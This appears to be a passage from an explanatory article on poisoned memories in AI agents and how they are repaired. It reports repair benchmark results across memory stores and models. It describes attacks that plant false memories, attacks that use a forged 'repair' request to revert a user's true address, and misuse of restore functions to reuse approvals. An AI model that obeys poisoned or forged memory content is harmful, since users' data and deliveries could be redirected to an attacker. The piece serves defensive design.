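The researchers tested four kinds of memory store with two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, and three language models. On average, the agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but kept all the good memories in only 62.5% and did both in 56.1%. The table shows successful repairs averaged over the three models.

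| Memory store | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own files | 68% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 62% | 51% |
| Mem0 with linked entities | 60% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 90% | 31% |

The memory store A-MEM did best with one agent program and worst with the other, so the store alone doesn't determine how well a repair works. The model also matters, since GPT-5.5 succeeded in 86% of cases with OpenClaw and Mem0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 35% with the same setup. The researchers ran each case once per configuration.

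Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could repair Dana's memory. The agent only has to preserve good memories that are still present after the attack, so it could pass without restoring Bristol if the attack had erased it. The repair also starts straight after the attack, so there are no later true updates, such as a new job, to lose. A test of Dana's case would need to overwrite a true record, add true updates afterwards, and check that the agent restores the record and keeps the updates.

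### When the repair request is the attack

An attacker can also report a true update as false. Suppose the attacker tells the assistant that Dana's change of address from Leeds to Bristol was a mistake and asks it to restore the old address. If the assistant complies, her parcels go to Leeds, where the attacker may be waiting for them.

This attack is harder to spot than the Hull email because Dana herself supplied the Leeds address in January, so the restored record would seem to have a trusted source. The software should therefore treat a restoration as a new write and give it no more authority than the person who requested it. For example, if only Dana can change her delivery address, the software should reject anyone else's request to restore an old one.

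An unconfirmed report can still justify caution. The assistant might hold the next parcel until Dana answers, while leaving the Bristol record alone. It shouldn't withdraw everything that depends on that record, because an attacker could then disable much of what the assistant remembers about her with one false report. Deleting records by source can also remove true ones. If someone forges an email from the removal firm and the developer deletes everything under the firm's name, the firm's real confirmation of her move is lost too.

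People with legitimate access can also misuse a restore function. *ACRFence* describes an employee who restores an agent to the moment just after it received an approval, then uses that approval for something else. It requires that a restore not repeat irreversible actions or make used credentials usable again. Ding and colleagues add that a restore can revive revoked permissions. They found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, so researchers have had few opportunities to study such abuse.

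PACMI's experiments assume that the new evidence is true, and *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* assumes that the list of faulty memories is correct. Neither measures how often a false report would succeed. Until someone does, the software should log each repair as a change, record its source, and keep a copy of any records the repair removes. If the report about Bristol proves false, Dana can then reverse the repair without losing what she has told the assistant since.
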